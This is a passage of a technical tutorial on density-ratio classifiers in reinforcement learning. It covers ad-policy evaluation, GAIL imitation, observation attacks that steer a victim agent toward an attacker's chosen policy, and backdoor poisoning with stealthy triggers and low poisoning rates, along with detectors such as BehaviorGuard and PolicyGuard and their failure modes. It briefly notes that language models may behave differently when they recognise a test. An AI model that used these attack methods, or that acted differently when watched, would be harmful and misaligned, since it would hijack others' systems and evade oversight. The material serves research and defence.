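*Beyond IPS* uses these ideas to choose between policies that select adverts. Meta can test only a few candidate policies on live users, so it wants to rank the candidates using logs from its current policy. It can't use the usual weights based on action probabilities, because auctions, filters and other steps after the adverts are ranked make it impossible to know how likely the current system was to show each one.

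Each data point is an impression, which pairs a user with an advert. The users are the same for every policy, so only the choice of advert distinguishes one policy's impressions from another's. In reinforcement-learning terms, the method compares state-action pairs. The researchers replay each candidate policy on the logged users to see which advert it would have picked. This is much easier than replaying a robot's policy, because a robot's actions change the states it encounters next.

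The multi-class classifier from the first section then scores each impression. If it gives probabilities of 0.2 for the current policy, 0.6 for candidate A and 0.2 for candidate B, the density ratios are 3 for A and 1 for B. Their average, 2, is the impression's weight when training a model to predict clicks. Applying this model to the adverts a candidate would have shown gives the candidate's estimated click rate.

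The researchers compared several methods in a simulator, with 70,000 logged impressions per trial and up to six candidates, and on live traffic with five candidates, where guessing would find the best one 20% of the time. The table shows how often each method picked the best candidate. Overlap is low when the effective sample size (ESS) is below 40% of the sample and high when it is at least 70%. The "correction" adds the click model's average error on logged impressions, weighted by the density ratio.

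| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap | Live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average of logged clicks | 60% | 65% | 71% | 24% |
| Unweighted click model | 67% | 87% | 96% | 36% |
| Weighted click model | 81% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
| Separate weighted model per candidate | 75% | 83% | 90% | 24% |
| Unweighted click model with correction | 82% | 93% | 100% | 38% |
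| Weighted click model with correction | 90% | 95% | 99% | 44% |

In the simulator, weighting helped most where overlap was low. The live results are much less certain because they come from 50 random subsamples of one dataset, so the gap between 36% and 40% is a difference of two subsamples. The top two candidates were nearly tied, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50. The researchers conclude that this set of candidates needs a live test.

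### When to stop trusting the logs

*Beyond IPS* also measures coverage with the *cold-start mass*, the share of a candidate's impressions that the classifier gives less than a set probability, such as 0.1, of coming from the current policy. For the robot, only steps in the server room fall below 0.1, so the cold-start mass is 5%. Unlike the ESS, the cold-start mass still counts the server room when the reference recordings contain no steps there, provided the classifier scores it correctly.

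More logged data eventually removes the other errors, but not the error on cold-start impressions. With unlimited logs and clicks scored between 0 and 1, the candidate chosen from the logs scores at most 2m below the best candidate, where m is the largest share of cold-start impressions under any candidate. The proposed rule is to trust the logs if this bound is below the loss the company can accept, and to run a live test otherwise.

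The rule is very cautious. Even in the high-overlap simulations, the average cold-start mass was about 12%, so the guaranteed limit was at least 0.24. The better methods lost less than 0.0005. The cutoff also depends on the number of candidates. With ten candidates identical to the current policy, the classifier would correctly give each of the 11 policies a probability of 0.09, so every impression would count as cold-start despite perfect overlap.

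A classifier that misses differences between policies makes the estimated ESS too high. When the researchers hid all the advert features from the classifier, every weight became equal and the estimated ESS rose from 59% to 100% of the sample. The weighted average of logged clicks then picked the best candidate only 27% of the time, down from 62%. A high ESS is therefore reassuring only if the classifier can recognise real differences. One way to check this is to include a policy known to behave differently.

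### A single verdict or a map

Accuracy, ESS and cold-start mass each summarise a whole dataset in one number, which may be enough to decide whether to run a live test, but not what to test. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that most earlier methods look for any shift, or for a fall in average performance, and so can miss a subgroup for which a model has become much worse. It proposes a search for such subgroups. Lu and colleagues' map shows where the scenarios differ, which is not always where the results differ. For example, the estimated distance between two weeks' scenarios was 0.068, but the rate of uncomfortable rides changed by only 0.0016.

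The regions a classifier identifies are also less stable than its overall accuracy. When Lu and colleagues changed the size or training of the embedding, global accuracy stayed between 54% and 56%. But an embedding of 10 numbers gave regions that hardly overlapped with the original ones, and one of 128 numbers gave no regions. The 10-number version corrected the test metric about as well as the original, so an accurate correction doesn't prove that the regions are right. Regions that reappear with several embeddings are more trustworthy.

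Coverage also matters in safety tests of language models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, give a model one transcript from a simulated test and one from real use, and ask it which is more realistic. This method prompts a model to compare transcripts instead of training a classifier on states. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 10% of pairs. The researchers then had the model criticise each step of the simulation and used its comments to revise the step, which raised the figure to 26%. The percentage measures how realistic the tests seem overall, and the comments help identify what to fix. However, the revised tests drifted further from the behaviour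 they were meant to examine.

A reliable map would greatly reduce the testing the robot needs. With only 50 recorded steps in the server room, sampling error there alone adds about 0.28 percentage points of uncertainty to the target policy's bump rate of 2.55%. Another 500 independent steps in that room would reduce this uncertainty to about 0.09 points, whereas 500 more steps of the reference policy's ordinary rounds would include only two or three in the server room.

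## Steering a victim agent towards an attacker's policy

A classifier that compares two policies can also supply a reward for making one behave like the other. Developers use such rewards to teach robots from demonstrations, and an attacker can use them to control someone else's agent by falsifying its observations.

### Learning to be mistaken for an expert

As an alternative to behavioural cloning, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed rewarding the learner for matching the expert's visits. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that look like the expert's. With the expert as the target policy and the learner as the reference policy, the reward is

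−log(1 − D),

which for an ideal classifier equals log(1 + p/q). (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is one minus the score used here.)

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy (the learner) is being trained to imitate its target policy (the expert), and the classifier's only input is the region. The learner's reward per step is 0.51 in the lobby and 2.40 in the server room. If the classifier never changed, the learner would do best by staying in the server room. GAIL therefore keeps retraining the classifier on the learner's latest runs. If the learner spent half its time in the server room, the ratio of expert to learner visits there would drop to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the reward to 0.10. Once the learner's visits match the expert's, the classifier's score is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 in every region, so the learner can't increase its reward by changing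 where it goes.

Ho and Ermon proved that the best value of the classifier's objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two visitation distributions. This divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and only one policy can produce a given distribution over state-action pairs. But matching the recordings perfectly would be a poor goal, because the learner would have to avoid every pair that happened to be missing from them.

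Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at controlling a humanoid robot with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on an arm-reaching task. GAIL's main drawback is that the learner needs about as much practice in the environment as the expert needed to learn from rewards. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents GAIL as one of three foundational imitation methods.

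### What the attacker can see and change

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, used this kind of imitation to attack a trained agent, the victim. The attacker has recordings of a target policy and wants the victim to behave the same way. The victim's policy stays fixed, but at each step the attacker replaces the state in the victim's input with a false one that differs from the true state by at most ε in any coordinate. For example, a false position reading doesn't move a robot, but it may cause the robot to drive somewhere else.

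Many earlier attacks on observations only tried to lower the victim's reward. An attack that steers the victim towards a specific behaviour may hardly affect that reward, which makes it harder to notice. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is made to slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, or to drive to a particular shop for the attacker's profit.

They distinguish three levels of access:

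- A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and its parameters. Earlier attacks that imposed a chosen behaviour needed this.
- A black-box attacker sees what the victim observes and which actions it takes.
- A no-box attacker sees only what the victim observes.

Even the no-box attacker can alter the victim's inputs and practise on the victim while learning the attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needs no such practice. The attacker learns about the victim only from prerecorded demonstrations of the task.

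### Treating the victim as part of the environment

Ordinary imitation learning adjusts the learner's own parameters. The attacker can't adjust the victim's, and without white-box access can't calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. Yamabe and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the victim and its surroundings as one larger environment. The attacker's action in this environment is the choice of a false state ŝ, and the next state is s′ with probability

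P(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ)T(s′|s, a).

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the victim takes action a when it observes ŝ, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads from the true state s to s′.

Their theorem shows that making the victim behave as much like the target policy as possible is equivalent to maximising a classifier-based reward in the larger environment, which standard reinforcement learning can do from experience alone. The theorem covers any measure of difference that can be written as the best value of a classifier's objective, including the one in GAIL.

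This doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, because the attacker can only choose among responses that the victim already gives to nearby observations. Suppose the delivery robot heads for the server room 2% of the time when it observes its true position, and at most 40% of the time when it observes any false position within the attacker's limit. The attacker can then raise the probability to at most 40%.

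The theorem also assumes an optimal classifier. In practice the classifier and the attack are trained together, and the theorem doesn't show that this training converges. Yamabe and colleagues found that attacks became much weaker when the two learned at badly matched speeds.

### When the victim's actions are hidden

GAIL's classifier needs the victim's actions, so a no-box attacker can't use it. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes a variant by Torabi and colleagues that learns from state transitions alone. Its classifier compares pairs of successive states, which show what the action did. If the robot is in the corridor at one step and in the server room at the next, an observer can tell that it went in without seeing the motor commands. A single state is less informative, since a robot in the doorway could be entering or leaving.

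In a deterministic environment, two successive states show exactly how an action affected the state, but in a random one they give only partial information about the action, because different actions can have the same result by chance. The attacker's recordings don't need to include actions, so in principle they could come from a machine with different controls.

### A reward without a threshold

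The attack doesn't need the threshold that flagging states requires, because the learning algorithm uses the reward from every step. The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their ranking, because the attacker may have to accept a low reward now to get higher ones later.

The attacker wants the classifier to give every state a score of 0.5, which would make it useless for flagging. These scores indicate success only if the classifier is good enough to notice any remaining differences between the states the victim visits and those the target policy visits. Once the attack has been learned, the attacker can discard the classifier. A defender can't simply train a copy to detect the attack, because that would require examples of the target policy. ORPO uses the same kind of classifier for the opposite purpose, to keep a policy close to a trusted one.

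### Making a robot arm do the opposite task

Yamabe and colleagues ran their main tests in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a victim on one task, such as opening a window, then tried to make it do the opposite, such as closing the window. The attacker could shift each of the 39 numbers in the victim's observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations and had access to 20 recorded episodes of the target policy.

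The imitation attack was compared with random noise and two stronger baselines, action matching and a reward-based attack. At each step, action matching uses the victim's parameters to find the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The reward-based attack learns from experience, like the imitation attack, but has access to the reward for the attacker's task. The table shows how often the victim completed the attacker's task in 50 episodes.

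| Attacker's task | Random noise | Action matching (white-box) | Reward-based (black-box) | Imitation (black-box) | Imitation (no-box) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
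| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 2% | 11% | 58% | 58% | 55% |

The black-box imitation attack did as well on average as the reward-based attack, although it had only demonstrations to learn from. Hiding the victim's actions lowered the attack's average by just three percentage points. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the small drop to Meta-World's deterministic transitions, so it could be larger in a more random environment.

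Action matching did badly despite having the most access. It chooses each false observation separately, without accounting for where the resulting action will lead. Yamabe and colleagues also found that in many states no false observation within the limit brought the victim's action close to the target policy's. An attack that plans ahead can sometimes steer the victim around such states.

No attack ever got the victim to open the drawer. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder when the victim and the target policy normally visit very different states and act differently there. Better demonstrations didn't help with opening the window, where the attacked victim's reward stayed at about 570 to 590 even when the target policy's own reward rose from 2,076 to 4,508.

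Average reward can make an attack look more successful than it is. In the faucet-opening task, the victim earned 3,031 under the black-box imitation attack, two thirds of the target policy's 4,544, but it completed the task in only 12% of episodes.

The attack worked nearly as well with four recorded episodes as with 20. It was weaker with only one, probably because a single recording doesn't cover the different starting positions. When Yamabe and colleagues limited the attack to smaller changes in the observations, some attacks succeeded completely from certain starting positions and failed completely from others.

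### Running robots and mazes

In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Yamabe and colleagues trained three running robots to only moderate performance, as a developer might limit a vehicle's speed for safety. The attacker's aim here was to make them run like fully trained robots. The black-box imitation attack closed 85% to 94% of the gap in reward. The reward-based attack did better on two of the three robots and exceeded the target policy's reward. Imitation provides no incentive to beat the demonstrations, and it may disturb a robot that already runs well by pushing it to run as demonstrated.

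The attack also worked in MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, when the victim observed its position as coordinates. In the smaller maze, it raised the victim's reward from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the target policy's 0.96. When the victim saw an image of the maze instead, the black-box attack raised the victim's reward only from 0.37 to 0.48, while a white-box attack raised it to 0.92. An image contains far more numbers to alter, which makes it harder to learn which changes are useful. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the black-box attack would work on a robot that relies on a camera.

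### Making the victim less sensitive early in a run

A common defence is to train the victim against simulated attacks, but the defender doesn't know what a real attacker will want. Training against reward-lowering attacks sometimes made the victim more vulnerable. When the attacker wanted the faucet closed, the strongest attack scored 3,409 against an undefended victim and 4,108 against one trained this way.

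Policy smoothing penalises the victim during training if small changes in an observation can greatly change its action probabilities. This leaves the attacker with fewer responses to choose from, whatever the target policy is, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's goal. But a policy that reacts too little to its observations may perform badly at its task.

Yamabe and colleagues' defence, *time-discounted robust training*, multiplies the smoothing penalty at step t by γᵗ, so it is strongest at the start of a run. They justify this with a bound on the attacker's gain:

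G² ≤ (2R²/(1 − γ)) Σₜ γᵗkₜ.

G is the increase in the attacker's average discounted reward per step, and R is the attacker's maximum reward in one step, assuming rewards are never negative. The term kₜ is the average KL divergence at step t between the victim's action probabilities given true observations and those given false observations.

The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. G can't exceed R, so with γ = 0.99 and the same k at every step, the bound is informative only if k is below 0.00005. In practice, the bound is useful for its weights γᵗ, which indicate where smoothing should help most.

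Early steps get more weight because a changed action can affect every later state but no earlier one. In the two-room example, a wrong turn at the first step puts the agent in the wrong room for 99% of its discounted time. If the agent reached the doorway only after 200 steps, the same mistake would affect about 13% of that time. Much of this difference comes from the discount. Without discounting, a wrong turn 200 steps into a 1,000-step run would still affect 80% of the run. An attacker who wants a car to stop at a crossing near the end of its route may care only about late steps, where this defence is weakest.

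In Meta-World, victims trained with the time-discounted penalty scored 28.2% higher on their original tasks than uniformly smoothed ones, averaged over the ten tasks. Yamabe and colleagues describe the robustness of the two methods as comparable, but there are two exceptions:

- When the attacker wanted the drawer closed, time discounting improved the victim's performance on its own task by 96.5%. However, the strongest attack earned 4,860 against it, compared with 4 against the uniformly smoothed victim.
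- When the attacker wanted the handle pressed, the improvement was 33.9%. The full results include an attack that earned 4,067 against the time-discounted victim, although the summary gives the strongest attack as 1,928, close to the 1,888 for uniform smoothing.

In the other eight tasks, robustness was similar and the average improvement was 19%. Uniform smoothing succeeded in the drawer task, but it also made the victim lose more than half of its normal reward.

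The advantage was smaller outside Meta-World. Performance on the original task was 0.5% to 21% higher than with uniform smoothing for the three running robots, and about the same in the mazes.

### Searching for unfamiliar states

An attacker who only wants the victim to fail doesn't need a target policy. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of such attacks called IMAP, which developers can also use to look for weaknesses. The attacker learns from whether the victim succeeds and gets an extra reward for exploring.

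The four variants explore differently. One spreads its visits across states as evenly as possible, and another looks for states that earlier versions of the attack didn't reach. A third draws the victim toward a chosen state, such as its starting position, and the fourth tries to act differently from its past versions.

IMAP judges how familiar a state is by measuring the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states. A large distance means a low visiting density. This requires no classifier, but it estimates how often one set of runs visits a state, not the ratio between two policies. In the delivery robot's building, IMAP might reward the attacker for getting the robot into the broom cupboard that neither policy enters. In the imitation attack, the attacker would have no reason to send the robot there, because the target policy's recordings don't include the cupboard.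 Distances, like a cut-off on q(s), also depend on the units of measurement, whereas a density ratio doesn't.

Zheng and colleagues tested 22 victims, most of them trained to resist attacks, on four running robots. The best of four IMAP variants beat an earlier black-box attack against 15 of the victims, though choosing the best of four gives IMAP an advantage. The variant that looks for states earlier versions missed had the best average on each of the four robots, but on two of them its lead over the earlier attack was less than 2%.

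Exploration helped more on nine tasks where the victim was rewarded only for reaching a goal. The same variant reduced the victims' average score from 0.97 to 0.28, while the earlier attack reduced it to 0.40. In a game where one simulated humanoid tries to block another, a version of IMAP raised the blocker's success rate from 60% to 84%. But exploration can distract the attacker. In one maze, drawing the victim toward its starting position left its score at 0.74, whereas the earlier attack had brought it down to 0.34. The score fell to 0.22 when Zheng and colleagues adjusted the exploration reward automatically during training.

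Uniform smoothing gave uneven protection against these attacks. The strongest attack variant reduced a smoothed HalfCheetah robot's reward by 18%, from 3,632 to 2,984, and a smoothed Hopper robot's by 65%, from 3,705 to 1,282.

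## Detecting when a backdoored agent has been triggered

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's training may be able to plant a *backdoor* instead of learning how to steer the agent afterwards. A backdoor is behaviour that the agent learns in training but shows only when a particular signal, the *trigger*, is present. In Kalra and colleagues' racing policy, the trigger was the red patch. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored agent as a combination of a good policy for normal states and a failing policy for states where the trigger is active.

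*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) gives the attacker two goals. In triggered states, the agent should act as the attacker wants. Otherwise, it should perform about as well as an agent trained without tampering. Ordinary tests won't expose an agent that meets the second goal unless the trigger appears in them.

If we treat the triggered behaviour as the target policy and the normal behaviour as the reference policy, a state classifier could learn which states go with the trigger. But training it requires recordings of both, and a defender who has just downloaded an agent usually has none of the triggered behaviour.

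### Triggers that could occur naturally

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, distinguish two kinds of trigger. An *out-of-distribution* trigger is something the agent would never meet in normal use, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of a game screen. An *in-distribution* trigger is an ordinary but uncommon state. In-distribution triggers are easier to use because an attacker can set them up in the agent's surroundings, whereas showing the agent an exact pixel pattern usually requires access to the connection between the camera and the network. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in a robot's starting position, with no added object to notice.

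A foreign patch is fairly easy to filter out because clean recordings contain nothing like it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested a defence by Bharti and colleagues that removes from an image anything that doesn't fit the way clean images vary. In Breakout, a game where a ball knocks tiles out of a wall, the defence removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, and the agent played well again. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile. Missing tiles are a normal part of the game, although the rules made that particular gap practically impossible.

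Looking for rare states may not help either. In one of Ashcraft and colleagues' environments, an agent walks down a corridor whose wall squares have random colours, and the trigger is a particular pattern on nine of them. With six colours there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, patterns, and each appears in about one episode in 10 million. The trigger is no rarer than any other pattern, so a check on the visiting frequency q(s) would flag all of them or none.

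Tests are also unlikely to include this trigger. The chance that it appears in 1,000 random episodes is about 0.01%. A three-square trigger would appear about five times. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that backdoored agents often misbehaved when a pattern merely resembled the trigger, which makes a test more likely to set off the backdoor. If an agent reacts to any pattern that differs from the trigger in at most two of the nine squares, 946 patterns set it off, and 1,000 episodes have a 9% chance of including one.

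In-distribution triggers can be harder to plant than foreign ones, but the difficulty depends on the task. In a grid where hazardous squares appear at random, the triggers were patterns of these squares, such as a cross. Only 13% of 741 training attempts produced an agent that reliably responded to its trigger, compared with 54% for a foreign trigger in a similar grid. For a wheeled robot whose trigger was the position of two moving blocks around it, 239 of 240 attempts worked.

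The boundary between the two kinds of trigger isn't always clear. The two blocks could drift into the trigger position by chance at any one step, but they would almost never stay there while the robot moved. The sequence of states is therefore arguably out-of-distribution, even though each state in it is in-distribution. A classifier that scores several steps together might detect this trigger even if one that scores single states can't.

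### Why acting rarely helps the attacker

A backdoor is harder to notice if the attacker needs to interfere at only a few steps. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can alter a tiny share of the training steps and, once the agent is in use, only what it observes. In four Atari games, poisoning 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps was enough to make the agents take the attacker's chosen action in every triggered state, yet they kept 94% to 100% of their normal performance when there was no trigger. In Breakout, showing the trigger in 0.47% of states reduced the agent's performance by 85%.

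A poisoning rate of 0.003% means 30 poisoned steps in a million. Someone who inspects 1,000 random training steps has a 3% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to inspect about 100,000 for a 95% chance. Cui and colleagues add that heavier tampering can lower the agent's normal performance, which might make its owner suspicious.

BadRL chooses which states to attack by how much a wrong action there would reduce the agent's future reward. It doesn't use the ratio of how often two policies visit a state, and the two criteria can select different states. For example, a doorway that both policies pass through equally often has a ratio of 1, but a wrong turn there may determine the outcome of the whole run.

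A literature search in late 2026 found no attack that uses a learned visitation ratio to decide where to act. In *RAT* (2024), the attacker learns to weight states by their importance to the attack. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) uses a learned density ratio, but it compares clean and triggered images rather than the states that two policies visit.

### Comparing clean runs with triggered ones

A defender who has recordings of triggered runs can train a classifier to tell them from clean runs. The classifier can detect both the trigger and its consequences. If the trigger sends the delivery robot to the server room, every later step there is further evidence, even if the trigger lasted only one step. But this evidence comes too late to keep the robot out of the server room.

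Researchers can record a triggered agent's activations by planting a backdoor themselves. Vyas and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding lava, but to walk into the lava when it saw the trigger, a cross of lava squares. They recorded the activations of 256 of the agent's neurons during 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view and 1,000 with the goal in view. Many neurons showed statistically significant differences. This doesn't prove that the backdoor caused the differences, because a cross of lava and a goal square look different to any agent. Vyas and colleagues don't report the same comparison for their clean agent.

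They then built a detector that learns only from clean episodes. It uses 10,000 of them to find the normal range of each of 64 neurons. In the best version, this range runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The detector flags an episode if too many values fall outside these ranges. It caught 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones.

This result was promising for 2024, but it came from one small grid world. Vyas and colleagues also picked the best of 720 combinations of ranges and limits by checking them against triggered episodes, which a real defender couldn't do.

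The detector's precision would be about 97% if half of all episodes were triggered. If only one in 1,000 were triggered, the detector would catch 92 of the 100 triggered episodes in every 100,000, but it would also raise 2,997 false alarms, so its precision would be about 3% (92/3,089). For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.09%. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a car could hand control to a human when the detector raises an alarm. At the measured false-alarm rate, this would interrupt about one normal drive in 33.

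### BehaviorGuard: scoring actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, ignore the state and score only the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. The score at each step is

½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose the delivery robot's probability of turning left has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If it suddenly rises to 0.30, it is four standard deviations from the mean and adds 8 to the score.

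BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining the average step score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it should flag about 5% of clean runs.

A score that ignores the state can miss an action that is wrong only in some states. Suppose a robot has four actions, gives one of them a probability of 1 at each step, and uses all four equally often. Each action's probability then has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The score is exactly 2 whichever action the robot takes, so turning left into a wall scores the same as turning left into a corridor.

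The method therefore relies on backdoors changing the agent's probabilities more broadly. Yu and colleagues report that they do, even when no trigger is present. In single-player games, the backdoored agents' scores were more spread out than those of clean agents, and in a two-player game they were less spread out. To see this difference, a defender needs runs of an agent known to be clean. If the baseline comes from the suspect agent, it already includes any permanent change, so the defender can detect only the change caused by the trigger.

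After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard also intervenes by replacing the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. The next table shows average scores in four Atari games and the win rate in a two-player game. SHINE is an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, SHINE |
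| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 571 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 952 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | – |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 45.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored normal performance in every game. In the timing test, it needed 1,000 clean episodes and took 35 minutes in total, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE. Its detection AUROC was above 0.90 in the Atari games. Against an attack that limits how much it alters the training rewards, BehaviorGuard recovered all the lost performance, while SHINE recovered 72%.

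With BehaviorGuard running, the Breakout agent oddly scored higher when the trigger was present (518) than when it wasn't (465). Replacing actions according to the time step also works surprisingly well, given that it ignores where the agent is. Atari games may suit this method because they tend to unfold in much the same way each time. A delivery robot that meets people in the corridor would probably need a better fallback.

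Yu and colleagues found the defence more reliable against sustained changes in behaviour than against isolated ones. An attack limited to single, scattered steps might never produce the five high scores in a row that start the intervention. They also say the baseline may need recalibrating when the agent or its opponents change, and they haven't yet tested attackers who deliberately keep the score low.

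### PolicyGuard: scoring states and actions together

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, ask how unfamiliar each state-action pair is, given what has happened so far in the run. They use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions come with a variance that grows with distance from the data. With one recorded point and the simplest settings, the variance at distance d is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

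where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ and 0.63 at a distance of ℓ.

The defender first records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment. A neural network summarises each episode up to each step, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these summaries. The model takes complete episodes as input, but a detector has to judge a step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the unfinished episode to the endings of many recorded ones, calculates the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. It needs no access to the agent's network or action probabilities.

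Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with a pixel patch as the trigger, and on four two-player games where the opponent's moves were the trigger. The average AUROC was 0.856 on the Atari games and 0.859 on the two-player games. It rose to 0.868 and 0.878 when the backdoor was a separate program that took over from a clean policy. Several other defences fell to about 0.5 against these separate-program backdoors. BehaviorGuard wasn't part of the comparison, but it looks for changes in trigger-free runs, and a backdoor of this kind would leave none.

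The error rates for single steps are still high. Against a recent attack called Q-Inception, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false-alarm rates of about 10%. At that rate, a clean run of 200 steps would have about 20 false alarms on average. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. A correct alarm could still come early enough to help, because the main tests used only the first four steps after the trigger, and the Atari agents typically needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail.

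Guo and Huang also proved that triggered steps get higher scores on average, but the proof assumes that these steps lie farther from the clean data than normal steps do. This assumption is reasonable when the trigger is a patch of random pixels, but much less certain when it is an ordinary though uncommon state, especially if the agent responds with an action it often takes. The experiments used pixel patches and randomly chosen opponent moves as triggers, so they don't show whether the assumption holds for such states.

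Attackers who knew about PolicyGuard did badly in Guo and Huang's tests. In two of the two-player games, they could make the backdoor work only by poisoning more than 40% of the training data, which lowered the agent's normal performance and raised its variance scores. Noisy observations were a bigger problem, because detection became much worse once random noise exceeded a moderate level. All the tests took place in simulators.

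### Finding a trigger without an example

All three detectors model clean runs and flag departures from them, so none estimates a density ratio between two policies. To estimate one, a defender could record the agent in actual use, label the recorded states 1 and the states from clean tests 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart.

Suppose an attacker shows the nine-square colour pattern in 100 of 10,000 episodes. The pattern then appears in 1% of episodes in deployment but only about one in 10 million in clean tests, so the density ratio is about 100,000. The pattern would stand out even though nobody had labelled it and it is naturally as common as every other pattern. This wouldn't work for a trigger used only once, because thousands of harmless patterns would also appear once. Harmless changes, such as a new poster in the corridor, would also get high ratios, so someone would still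 have to check how the agent behaves in the flagged states.

A defender with a simulator can also look for the trigger before the agent is deployed. Trying all 10 million colour patterns at one per second would take 117 days, so the search has to be selective. Chen and colleagues use a tree search to look for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent lose. Their method needs neither clean recordings nor access to the network. It found triggers more than 99% of the time in a game between simulated humanoids. Planning a few steps ahead whenever a known trigger appeared raised the agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

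The search looks for low rewards, so it could miss a trigger that makes the delivery robot photograph the server room without delaying its deliveries. It can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Zheng and colleagues' attacks made many agents without backdoors fail, so a sequence that defeats an agent isn't proof that someone tampered with its training.
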